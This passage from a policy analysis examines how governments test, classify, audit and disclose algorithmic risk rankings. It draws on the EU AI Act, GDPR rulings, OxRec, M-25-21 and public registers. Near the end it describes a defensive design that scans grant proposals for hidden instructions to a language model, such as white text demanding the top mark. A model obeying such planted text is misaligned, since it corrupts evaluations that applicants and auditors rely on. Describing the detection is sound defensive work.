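Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would show that using an algorithm is acceptable at all, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. If staff will use the score, the agency would test whether people decide better with it, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring staff afterwards. The public or an elected body would review the evidence and approve or reject the plan. He models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

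The evidence on human review is more mixed than Green suggests. Many of the experiments he cites used laypeople who had no information beyond the model's inputs, while Allegheny's staff caught real errors and a tenth of the judges in the later study beat the algorithm. This weakens his claim that people generally can't do the job, but it supports his demand for local tests, because an agency can't know in advance whether its own reviewers can do it.

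Reviewers may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. A person who faces detention or the loss of a benefit can tell an official about a new job or a mistaken record, and the official can act on that information. Green partly accepts this. He wants people to make decisions that need discretion, and would keep untrustworthy algorithms out of those decisions.

Elected councillors asked to approve a model may be no better than caseworkers at judging it, and they can approve a bad one for political reasons. Their approval also soon goes out of date if nobody repeats the tests. But councillors can see evidence about thousands of cases together, where faults like OxRec's show up. EDPS describes a proposal by Laux (2023) to spread responsibility more widely. Organisations would have to justify their systems in writing, overseers would serve limited terms and decide in groups, and the people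 affected could go to court. EDPS treats human review as one safeguard among several and says it can't make up for a defective algorithm.

Green's rule also sets a higher standard for the new method than for the old one, since few agencies have tested how well their staff decide without a score. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and stopped Smart Check when the pilot failed to show an improvement, which is close to what Green recommends. But smaller agencies may not be able to afford such tests for every tool they consider.

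## What do laws require, and where do the duties stop?

Laws on government risk rankings mostly impose three duties: to test the tool, to involve a person in the decision, and to assess the effects on people before the tool goes into use. None of the main laws sets a minimum precision or recall. Each duty depends on a classification, such as whether the tool counts as AI or whether its output counts as a decision. The agency or its supplier usually makes the initial classification, which exempts many rankings from the duties.

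### Predicting crime from a profile

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". Since February 2025, it has banned the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on personality traits or on profiling, which means evaluating people by automatically processing their personal data. The ban does not cover tools that help officials assess whether someone took part in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

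The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that this does not prohibit all crime forecasting. A map of the blocks where burglary is most likely, like those in Shreveport and Plainfield, ranks places rather than people.

The word "solely" also limits the ban. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that the ban doesn't cover the Dutch probation tool OxRec, which at first sight looked like a banned system because it profiles people to predict offending. The inspectorate's reason was that a probation officer makes the final risk estimate and doesn't rely on profiling alone. If officers merely copied the score, the probation service would lose that defence.

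### The duty to test

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits, estimating the risk that someone will offend or become a victim of crime, and assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter a country. Developers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to log events automatically, and they must state accuracy figures in the instructions. The Act doesn't specify an accuracy measure or threshold, so a developer could report only an AUC. In the earlier border example, the AUC was 0.95 although fewer than one flag in a hundred was correct.

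Agencies must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. OxRec predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years. If the probation service deleted its logs after six months, it could not compare the predictions with the outcomes or find everyone affected by a fault. A suitable period for such a tool should therefore be much longer.

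The list omits most rankings of places and assets, including those used for fire inspections, drug-factory inspections and flood planning, but it includes safety components used in running infrastructure such as a water supply. The Act's preamble also excludes administrative work by tax and customs authorities from the law-enforcement category. A model that picks taxpayers for audit may therefore be exempt from duties that probably apply to one that picks benefit claimants for investigation.

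In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that would spell them out were late.

| System | Date by which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authority's existing system for a listed use, with no significant design change | 2 August 2030 |

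An agency that starts using a tool in November 2027 can wait almost three years before it has to comply. This grace period applies to a type of system, so it also covers new copies of the same design. A significant change to the design ends the grace period, which gives agencies a reason not to improve a poor model. The inspectorate recommended new weights for OxRec, but it is uncertain whether regulators would treat them as a significant change.

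Another part of the European Union amendment, which already applies, lets agencies as well as developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias, if other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. This could help agencies that have never been able to test their rankings by ethnic group, but it does not require any agency to do so.

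### Whether a fixed formula is AI

The Act's duties apply only to AI systems. The Act defines these as machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid classed OxRec as high-risk AI, but not the three points-based tools that probation officers use for sexual offences.

The probation service objected that OxRec does not keep learning. The inspectorate replied that the definition doesn't require this, because under it a system "may" adapt after deployment. In its view, OxRec meets the definition because a computer derived the weights from the records of past prisoners whose outcomes were known, which is a form of machine learning. People devised the scoring rules of the other three tools, so the inspectorate concluded that those tools do not infer.

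Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, think both conclusions are less certain than the inspectorate suggests. In a Cox model such as OxRec, researchers choose the risk factors and how to combine them, and the computer only calculates the weights. A neural network can also find combinations itself, such as a separate risk group of young people with many convictions. A court could decide that only the second kind of method involves inference. However, many spam filters also just fit weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call that machine learning.

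The European Commission favours a broad reading that would include OxRec, but its guidelines are not binding. Bijlsma and colleagues think a narrower reading is also defensible, and expect the EU's Court of Justice to settle the matter.

They also doubt the inspectorate's reason for leaving out the other three tools. The Act's exception for rules written entirely by people seems to be meant for simple operations, such as filtering a customer database. The points in STATIC-99R come from statistical research. (If officers filled in the same form on paper, it would not be a machine-based system and the Act would not apply.)

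A broad reading of the definition would cover much of the everyday statistics used in education, lending and medicine, though not all of it would be high-risk, while a narrow reading would leave out scores that can affect a person's liberty. Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between the two, and they warn that regulators in 27 countries may interpret the definition differently in the meantime.

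Whichever reading prevails, whether a tool counts as AI is a poor guide to whether it needs testing. A programmer can mistakenly swap two formulas in a points-based tool as easily as in one fitted to data. Officers agreed with the combined result of the three sexual-offence tools, which the inspectorate does not class as AI, in 82.1% of cases, compared with 78% for OxRec. A mistake in those three tools could therefore affect decisions just as much.

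Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. Its definition names rules-based systems and regression alongside machine learning, so an agency could not avoid the directive by arguing that its formula was only statistics.

### Preparatory tasks

A system for a listed use can be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk. It may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or only prepares for someone else's assessment. But a system that profiles people never qualifies. A model that gives every benefit claimant a risk score is therefore high-risk, even if the agency describes the score as a first step.

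Language models make the exemption for preparatory tasks harder to apply. A program that copies dates and addresses from a case file may well be preparatory, but if its summary adds that the parents seem unreliable, it has started to evaluate them. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification that cover this exemption, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

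The developer decides whether the exemption applies, records the reasons and registers the system. The European Union amendment shortened the registration form, which no longer requires a summary of those reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but they have to know which systems to ask about.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a separate protection that applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency would usually rely on the last exception.

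In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on how this applies to scores, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit rating from SCHUFA, a German company. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

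The Court was concerned that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The company that calculated the score would be outside the rule, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Government divides the work in the same way when a supplier or a central data unit scores people for caseworkers elsewhere. After SCHUFA, a caseworker's signature on the letter may not be enough to keep the score outside the rule.

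The ruling doesn't define when officials draw too strongly on a score, and a high rate of agreement between officials and scores isn't enough to show that they do. In the Dane County trial, the judge often required cash bail where the PSA recommended it, even without seeing the recommendation. An agency could likewise compare decisions made with and without a score to find out how strongly its staff draw on it. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to police and probation work, because a separate directive with somewhat different wording covers automated decisions there.

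*Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advises that human reviewers should consider every relevant factor, including facts the algorithm did not use. For example, an algorithm may treat a very large sum as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is blank because the person's address is protected. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated.

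The authority recognises that reviewers have biases of their own and that their requests for more information can burden the person concerned. It also warns that attention to the details of review may hide a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical however carefully someone checks it. Its questions are not a checklist, so an agency can't prove that its review is meaningful by citing the number of minutes spent or decisions overridden.

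By these standards, the review of OxRec scores looks weak. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the software showed officers the result immediately before asking for their own final rating, and that officers had to give reasons for departing from it. If OxRec rated someone low and the officer thought medium, one training podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was within a point or two of the medium category and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly.

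The inspectorate also interviewed five officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate and could decide a doubtful case, but others stressed that they still had to justify their rating in full. An earlier university study found that OxRec generally did not determine officers' final ratings, although it was the strongest influence for violent reoffending. A court could reasonably find the officers' involvement meaningful, but it would have to look at how they worked and not just at the manual.

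For high-risk systems, the AI Act will also require agencies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must allow these people to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. The European Union amendment has already weakened a related duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

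The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, as long as they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. British agencies still have to work out what "meaningful" requires.

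These rules protect individuals from decisions about them, which leaves several gaps. Choosing someone for a fraud check may not always have a "similarly significant" effect, even if the check delays a payment. If a hotline model wrongly ranks a child as low risk, there may be no decision to review. The police assessment of the Aston Villa match contained false claims from an AI search, but these rules might not have covered it because it concerned an event rather than individuals.

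### Screening air passengers

The Court of Justice set more specific conditions in June 2022, when it upheld the European directive on airline passenger records but restricted how governments may use it (case C-817/19). Under the directive, airlines send these records to a unit in each member state, which compares them with police databases and risk criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

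The directive requires officials to set the risk criteria in advance. The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It added that because such systems are opaque, it might be impossible to establish why they had flagged a passenger, which would deprive that person of an effective remedy. The criteria must be specific and proportionate, must not discriminate directly or indirectly, and must take account of facts that weaken suspicion as well as those that support it.

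The ruling leaves it unclear how it applies to a model that a computer has fitted to past data and officials have then frozen. Such a model does not change by itself, but its criteria may be no easier to understand than those of a model that does. Freezing a model also doesn't make it accurate, as OxRec's seven years of wrong scores show.

According to figures before the Court, at least five out of six people flagged by automated processing in 2018 and 2019 were found on individual review to have been matched incorrectly, so precision was at most 17%. The share who had actually done something wrong could be lower still, because a match that a reviewer upholds is only a suspicion.

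The Court relied on human review rather than setting a maximum error rate. Staff must individually examine every match before the unit passes it on, following clear rules and objective criteria, and must document what they did. If the review and the automated result conflict, the authorities must give preference to the review. This requires much more than Article 22 does, but it applies only to people the system flags, so a unit could comply in every case without knowing how many serious criminals its criteria miss.

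### "A principal basis" in the United States

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which imposes extra duties on US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact,'* agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them for poor performance and harm, and train the people who use them. People affected must have access to timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had until early April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the tools.

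An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer has to determine in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses, including biometric identification, meet this test. Officials can decide that a particular tool does not, but they must track these decisions. Agencies differed in how they classified their tools in their 2025 inventories.

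| Agency | AI uses classed as high-impact |
|---|---|
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Department of Justice | 36% |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | 23% |
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | 2 of nearly 450 |
| NASA | 1 of 425 |

These shares alone do not show that anyone misclassified a tool. An agency with hundreds of AI office assistants will have a low share however careful it is. FedScoop says it could not tell whether HHS had made mistakes. But HHS runs health and child welfare programmes, and none of the four uses it had put under extra safeguards in 2024 was classed as high-impact in 2025.

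One of the four tools handled reports about the safety of children who had left the government's care. In 2024 HHS said the tool would triage the backlog and recommend which reports to prioritise. A very similar entry in the 2025 inventory doesn't mention prioritisation. HHS reasons that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and checking completeness, and that its output is not a principal basis for decisions. If the tool no longer ranks the reports, the new classification may be right. If staff still use its output to choose which report to read first, a child could wait longer because of it.

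Another HHS tool, not yet in use, would do "the first cut at scoring" essays for health scholarships. HHS didn't list it as presumed high-impact. Whether it should be depends on what happens to applicants with low scores. The score may matter little if staff read every essay, but if they read only the top-scoring half, they will reject the other applicants based on the score alone.

DHS gives similar reasons for some of its border and immigration tools. Its Autonomous Surveillance Towers detect people, vehicles and animals near the border and alert agents when an object is probably a person. In its inventory, the department says the towers are not high-impact because "the AI merely alerts to the presence of an item it ...".

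Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that human reviewers lack the independence DHS relies on. She argues that people can't forget an output once they have read it, so it becomes part of the basis for what they do next. She adds that the towers' software selects what to flag and what to ignore, and that agents follow its alerts because they cannot watch the whole border themselves. Her other example is ELITE, an app that immigration officers use to map potential deportation targets.

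Her argument about influence is too broad. Almost everything an official reads has some influence, and if that were enough, the word "principal" would exclude almost nothing. Her argument about selection is much stronger. An agent can look at the screen and check whether a flagged shape is a person, but can't check whether the software missed someone a mile away. If agents respond to 40 alerts in a night and would have gone to only five of those places without the towers, the alerts are clearly a principal basis for the other 35 trips, whatever the agents decide when they arrive.

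DHS could argue that sending out a patrol has no significant effect on anyone's rights, and that an agent decides separately whether to make an arrest. Froude answers that even an encounter with armed agents can have serious consequences for a migrant. The two sides can reasonably disagree about what counts as "significant". It is harder to argue that human review alone puts the system outside the test, since the test refers to "a" principal basis and a decision can have more than one.

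State laws that rely on human review raise the same problem. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that a reviewer may remain formally responsible while deferring to the machine. Yet under M-25-21, an agency can cite the reviewer's presence to argue that it is exempt from all the extra safeguards, including the testing that might show whether the reviewer helps.

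### Impact assessments

The AI Act will require a European public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. The body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what specific harms they may suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then report the results to the national regulator. It can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases. Safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt.

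This duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk duties. It sets no standard that a tool must meet, so an agency could write that a tool will wrongly flag thousands of people and still use it, unless another law prohibits that. Data protection law is somewhat stricter, because an agency that can't reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. But agencies don't always carry out the assessments the law requires. The Dutch probation service never did the data protection assessment that was already required for OxRec.

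In the United States, the assessment under M-25-21 covers effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, according to Froude. Agencies need to complete it only for high-impact tools, so an agency can decide that a tool is not high-impact without first assessing those effects.

In Canada, federal agencies first complete a questionnaire about each system's purpose, data and likely effects, and the answers determine which of four levels the system is assigned. The duties increase with the level. A system at the lower two levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at the upper two a person must make the final decision, and requirements such as outside expert review become more demanding.

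Grading the duties by level saves effort on trivial systems, but the agency itself fills in the questionnaire that sets each tool's level. A few optimistic answers could move a tool from the third level to the second and remove the need for a human decision. The grading also treats human judgement as the right safeguard for the most serious decisions, but reviewers who lack useful information may make the results worse.

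### National security

The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body carries out the work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the updated text keeps this exclusion unchanged. The GDPR does not cover national security activities either. M-25-21 excludes AI in national security systems, and the first version of Canada's directive had a similar exclusion.

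The European exclusion covers only tools used "exclusively" for security. If an intelligence service and a police force use the same software to rank suspects, the Act still covers the police force's use for ordinary crime. A government also can't avoid EU law merely by citing terrorism. The passenger-records directive is partly about terrorism, but the Court still reviewed the criteria, the false positives and the human checks because the directive requires airlines and national authorities to process people's data.

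A ranking used only for national security may therefore be exempt from all the testing and assessment duties described here, even though a false positive could put someone under surveillance or stop them from travelling. Human rights law still applies, including the European Convention on Human Rights in countries that are party to it, but people can rarely challenge a score they don't know exists.

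## What must an agency show its overseers and the people ranked?

An agency must give its overseers, the outside bodies that can demand evidence or stop a system, enough evidence to repeat its tests. This requires keeping records, because an auditor can't test a score without them. The agency must also tell people that they have been scored, since they can't otherwise challenge the score, and give them enough evidence to find mistakes in their own cases.

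### The evidence file

An agency can build a single file of evidence as it designs, tests and uses a ranking. An auditor can recompute or check part of the file but has to take the rest on trust.

| Item in the file | What an auditor can recompute or check | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and alternatives | How well a simple rule would have ranked the same cases | That officials seriously considered the alternatives |
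| Data sources | Totals, gaps, and a sample of entries against the original files | That events nobody recorded follow the same pattern |
| Test results with margins of error | Every measure, from each case's score and outcome | That the agency did not leave out less flattering tests |
| Errors by group | The same measures for each group | That the records put people in the right groups |
| Version history | Past scores, by running the stored version on the stored inputs | That no unrecorded version was in use |
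| Review statistics | Override rates, time per case and outcomes after overrides | That reviewers read the file as well as the score |
| Complaints and incidents | Numbers, response times and overlap with other bodies' records | That people who were harmed knew there was a score |

Test results are the easiest for an auditor to recompute, if the file contains every case and not just summary figures. Omitted tests are harder to find. If analysts try 20 measures and report only the best one, an auditor can recalculate it and get the same answer without learning about the other 19. The agency can reduce this problem by giving the auditor a dated test plan before a silent trial begins.

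Outsiders who have only the summary figures can check whether those figures are consistent. Chouldechova's formula links the base rate, precision, recall and false positive rate, so any three of them determine the fourth. The city's base rate of 3%, precision of 24% and recall of 40% imply a false positive rate of 3.9%. If the city published a false positive rate of 2%, at least one of the four figures would be wrong.

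To check past scores, an auditor can draw 300 cases at random and run the stored model on them again. If every score matches, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all scores differ from what the stored model produces. The agency must have kept the inputs used for each original score, because the model will give different scores if old incomes and addresses have been overwritten. A perfect match doesn't show that the stored model is correct. Checking that requires an independent calculation, like the one that exposed the faults in OxRec.

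An auditor can estimate how many complaints are missing from an agency's log by comparing it with an ombudsman's list. Suppose the agency has logged 40 complaints about a ranking, the ombudsman has 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The log then contains 40% of the ombudsman's complaints. If it contains the same share of all complaints, there were about 100, and the log is missing 60. The estimate will be too low if people who complain to one body are more likely to complain to the other.

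### Public registers

People can use a public register to find out which systems exist. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, agencies provide a short summary of each tool, followed by details of its owner, purpose, data, risks and role in decisions. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, with exemptions for sensitive information. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. A good record can still be informative, such as the one for the Universal Credit advances model, which shows that staff never see the model's risk rating.

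The Dutch register had larger gaps. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 public bodies were using or had used 433 AI systems, and that only 5% of these were in the register. The bodies had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half the systems. The auditors also saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk. Even when a system is listed, its entry may be uninformative. The entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, omits the results of the failed pilot.

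A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to list every "high-risk" automated decision system in the state government each year. The definition covers systems that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For the first list, the department emailed instructions to 204 agencies. According to its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 replied and none reported such a system.

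The prison and unemployment departments were among those that replied. Yet KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the prison department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, and that a fraud detection system had paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people over Christmas 2020.

The next list, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), has six systems in use. The prison department uses three: COMPAS, a reoffending score called the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), and a tool that recommends responses to parole violations. California State University uses an exam-monitoring program and a detector of AI-written essays, and the unemployment department uses a fraud detector. According to KPBS, the technology department said in the inventory that it found more systems because it examined the answers more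 thoroughly and met with agencies.

The interviews described in the 2026 inventory were with agencies that had already reported a system, so they could easily lead an agency to withdraw an entry but couldn't uncover a system at an agency that had reported none. Six agencies withdrew seven systems. The transport department withdrew two of them because they inform broad research and have no material effect on individuals. Many rankings of places could stay off the inventory for the same reason.

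None of the six entries contains an error rate. CSRA scores people from 1 to 5 on their likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release, and its entry describes some good practice. Before an update, the prison department and the University of California, Irvine, each run the algorithm separately to check that the results are accurate. The university has also revalidated the scoring program, but the entry omits the results. The unemployment department says it monitors false positives but gives no number, and it promises a thorough analysis if anyone detects bias. The entries for the two university programs list no accuracy tests.

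The entry for CSRA also shows how narrow an appeal can be. A score of 5 excludes a prisoner from community re-entry programmes and leads to stricter parole supervision. But the prison department "cannot change automated CSRA scores", and a prisoner has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. A prisoner can get a wrongly recorded conviction corrected, but the entry describes no way to argue that the formula gives convictions too much weight.

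Registers also depend on agencies knowing which tools their staff use. The chief constable of West Midlands Police told MPs that his force did not use AI, although a staff member had already used it for the football assessment.

### How auditors examine algorithms

Auditors can ask for more than an agency chooses to publish. The Netherlands Court of Audit developed a framework for auditing algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions in all four areas.

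A year later the Algemene Rekenkamer's auditors applied the framework to nine algorithms (*Algoritmes getoetst*, 2022). They chose systems that had a large effect on people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems, so the results can't be generalised to the whole government. For each risk in the framework, agencies had to explain their safeguards and supply documents. At least two auditors judged whether each safeguard worked, and the agency could respond with more evidence. The auditors then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high, and an algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

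Three of the nine algorithms passed, and all three were technically simple. One matched traffic fines to vehicle owners, one helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive, and one sent municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. At the other six organisations, managers could not tell whether only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The identity documents agency had outsourced the software that checks passport photos under a contract without clear terms about the algorithm, so it could not check whether the software still worked as intended or which facial features it used. The police had not checked their crime forecasts for bias.

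One of the failures was a risk model for pandemic business support, which approved low-risk claims automatically and sent the rest to officials. The agency had used past experience to develop new versions but had not analysed the differences between what businesses claimed and what they received, so it could not tell whether it was approving and rejecting the right claims.

The framework mainly tests safeguards, such as whether an agency documents the model's quality and monitors its output. It sets no minimum accuracy, so an algorithm with poor but well-documented precision could pass. It also covers how an agency checks that outputs follow correctly from inputs, which might have exposed the lack of such a check on OxRec. The auditors used documents, interviews and access to the models, but their published method does not include recalculating scores, which was necessary to find the swapped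 formulas.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a similar framework in 2021. It groups practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives questions and audit procedures for each practice. In 2024 GAO used it to examine a Department of Homeland Security tool that detects personal information in reports of cyber threats. The department had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool or assessed the data's reliability. GAO also found that the department's AI inventory included a cybersecurity system that was not AI.

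The Dutch auditors continued this work in May 2026. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) called for improvements to the algorithm customs officers use for export checks. Its companion report on the justice ministry, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), covers a police algorithm called iTrechter.

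MPs on parliament's digital affairs committee then sent the auditors questions, published in the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). They asked how many iTrechter profiles used personal data without enough justification from the police. They also asked whether the police had explained why the police could not give access to information about the system's security, which suggests that even a national auditor doesn't always get full access.

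### What courts have let people see

Four court cases differed widely in how much the people affected could see. Two concern scores that measure something other than risk, but checking those scores poses the same problem.

| Case | What the affected people saw | What stayed hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | The defendant's COMPAS scores and the answers and records behind them | How COMPAS weighed them | The sentence stood, but future reports had to carry warnings |
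| Houston teachers, federal court in Texas, 2017 | Their performance scores and a general account of the method | The equations, code and data needed to recalculate the scores | The judge let a due-process claim proceed, and the school district settled |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, federal court in Idaho, 2016 | At first a care budget; during the lawsuit, the formula and its data | Little, once the plaintiffs had the formula | The court found a violation of due process |
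| SyRI, The Hague, 2020 | Nothing, unless they asked whether there was a risk report on them | The risk model and the factors it used | The court struck down the legislation behind the system |

Eric Loomis could correct a wrong answer about himself, but he could not test how the risk score weighted his answers. The Wisconsin court thought this was enough as long as judges were warned, among other things, that the supplier kept its method secret and that nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but still can't tell whether a particular score is too high.

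In the Idaho case, the state used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and at first withheld it as a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs had the formula, they could examine how the state had built it, which no recipient could have learned by checking their own file. The state had discarded about two thirds of its records because of gaps and errors, then fitted the formula to the rest.

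The Houston scores compared students' test results with predictions, and the district used them in decisions about dismissing teachers. The judge noted that correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores. Anyone on a ranked list has a similar problem. The owner of the building ranked 501st can check every fact about their own building and still not know whether the one ranked 480th belongs above it.

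SyRI linked government records to flag people for fraud investigations. The Dutch state refused to disclose the model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. A court ruled that the system interfered too much with private life, partly because neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The court did not establish that SyRI discriminated.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data (case C-203/22). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. It could be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

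A tool like OxRec could provide such an explanation. In the earlier example, drug misuse raised a person's risk from 20% to 33%. A man who learned this could dispute the record of drug misuse. But software that used the wrong formula would give him an equally clear explanation. Where capacity sets the cut-off, he would also need to know what the cut-off was on the day of the decision. The right applies to automated decisions, so an agency whose staff exercise real judgement may not owe him this explanation.

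### Trade secrets, gaming and classified systems

Suppliers often claim that their models are trade secrets. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that intellectual property law can get in the way of civil rights, and that courts too often deny defendants access to the source code behind the evidence against them. She proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, among other measures. Such protection would help only where an employee knows about a problem.

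An agency can avoid much of this conflict by securing access for auditors in the contract. The Dutch passport-photo software became a black box because the agency had not secured this access. In the Houston case, the judge accepted that the supplier could keep its secrets, but reasoned that if the secrecy made fair treatment impossible, the remedy was for the district to stop using the scores. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice required companies that claim a trade secret to give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. A member state can't exclude all such information from disclosure in advance.

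Agencies also fear that people will game a ranking, but the risk depends on what the agency discloses. A prisoner can't change his age or past convictions after reading how CSRA works, and a landlord who fixes a locked exit to avoid an inspection has done what the city wanted. But if a benefits agency published that it never checks claims below €1,000, dishonest claimants would keep their claims under that amount. The Algemene Rekenkamer disclosed that a low claim could help a business get automatic approval for pandemic support, but did not publish the amount. Random checks of unflagged cases also discourage gaming, because no claimant can be sure of avoiding them.

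Classified systems need a different arrangement. In its 2022 ruling on passenger records, the Court of Justice held that authorities need not reveal the screening criteria to a passenger when they first handle the case, but the passenger must be able to understand how the screening works well enough to decide whether to sue. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

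An agency can therefore give different people different kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication of the formula and code | Whether the published calculation is correct, and what score it gives a particular person | Whether the agency runs that code, or how accurate it is, unless outcomes are also available |
| Access for cleared inspectors | Accuracy, group errors and software faults, even in a secret system | Anything the public can verify for itself |
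| Publication of aggregate results | How many people the agency wrongly flags, and whether its figures fit together | Whether the underlying data are complete, or whether one person's score is right |
| Cryptographic proof | Which model and input produced a particular score | Whether the score is accurate or fair |

Full publication suits simple formulas for low-stakes decisions, such as choosing buildings for fire inspections. For a secret system, inspectors with security clearance are the only outsiders who can test accuracy case by case, so they also need statistical skills. Aggregate results are useful in both cases. In Amsterdam, the journalists learned more from the totals of their tests than they would have from figures chosen by the city, though they still had to trust the city to run the tests properly.

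People who are ranked may want less technical detail than auditors do. Dutch research cited by the Algemene Rekenkamer found that they mainly want to know about privacy, human control and why an algorithm is used.

### Proving which model ran

Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program ran on a computer without seeing the program itself. It works as follows:

1. The computer runs the program in a protected area of memory that even its own operating system can't read.
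2. The processor calculates a hash of the program and its settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
3. The processor signs the hash, together with a fresh random number supplied by the checker, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this to language models that help assess research proposals. Its design produces a signed, timestamped record for each proposal that links the original document, the cleaned-up text given to the model, the model and scoring instructions, and the resulting score. An auditor could then detect if someone had changed the score afterwards, used the wrong version or given the model an altered document. The software would also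 look for hidden instructions to the model, such as white text asking for the highest mark, and record what it found.

A benefits agency could use the same method for risk scores. But Bicakci stresses that attestation can't prove that an evaluation is fair or correct. If the Dutch probation service had used it, the records would have confirmed for seven years that officers were running the approved software, even though that software contained swapped formulas. Attestation also can't detect that a caseworker entered the wrong income. If the agency controls the records, staff could run a file several times and keep only the score they prefer. To prevent this, an outside body would have to log every run.

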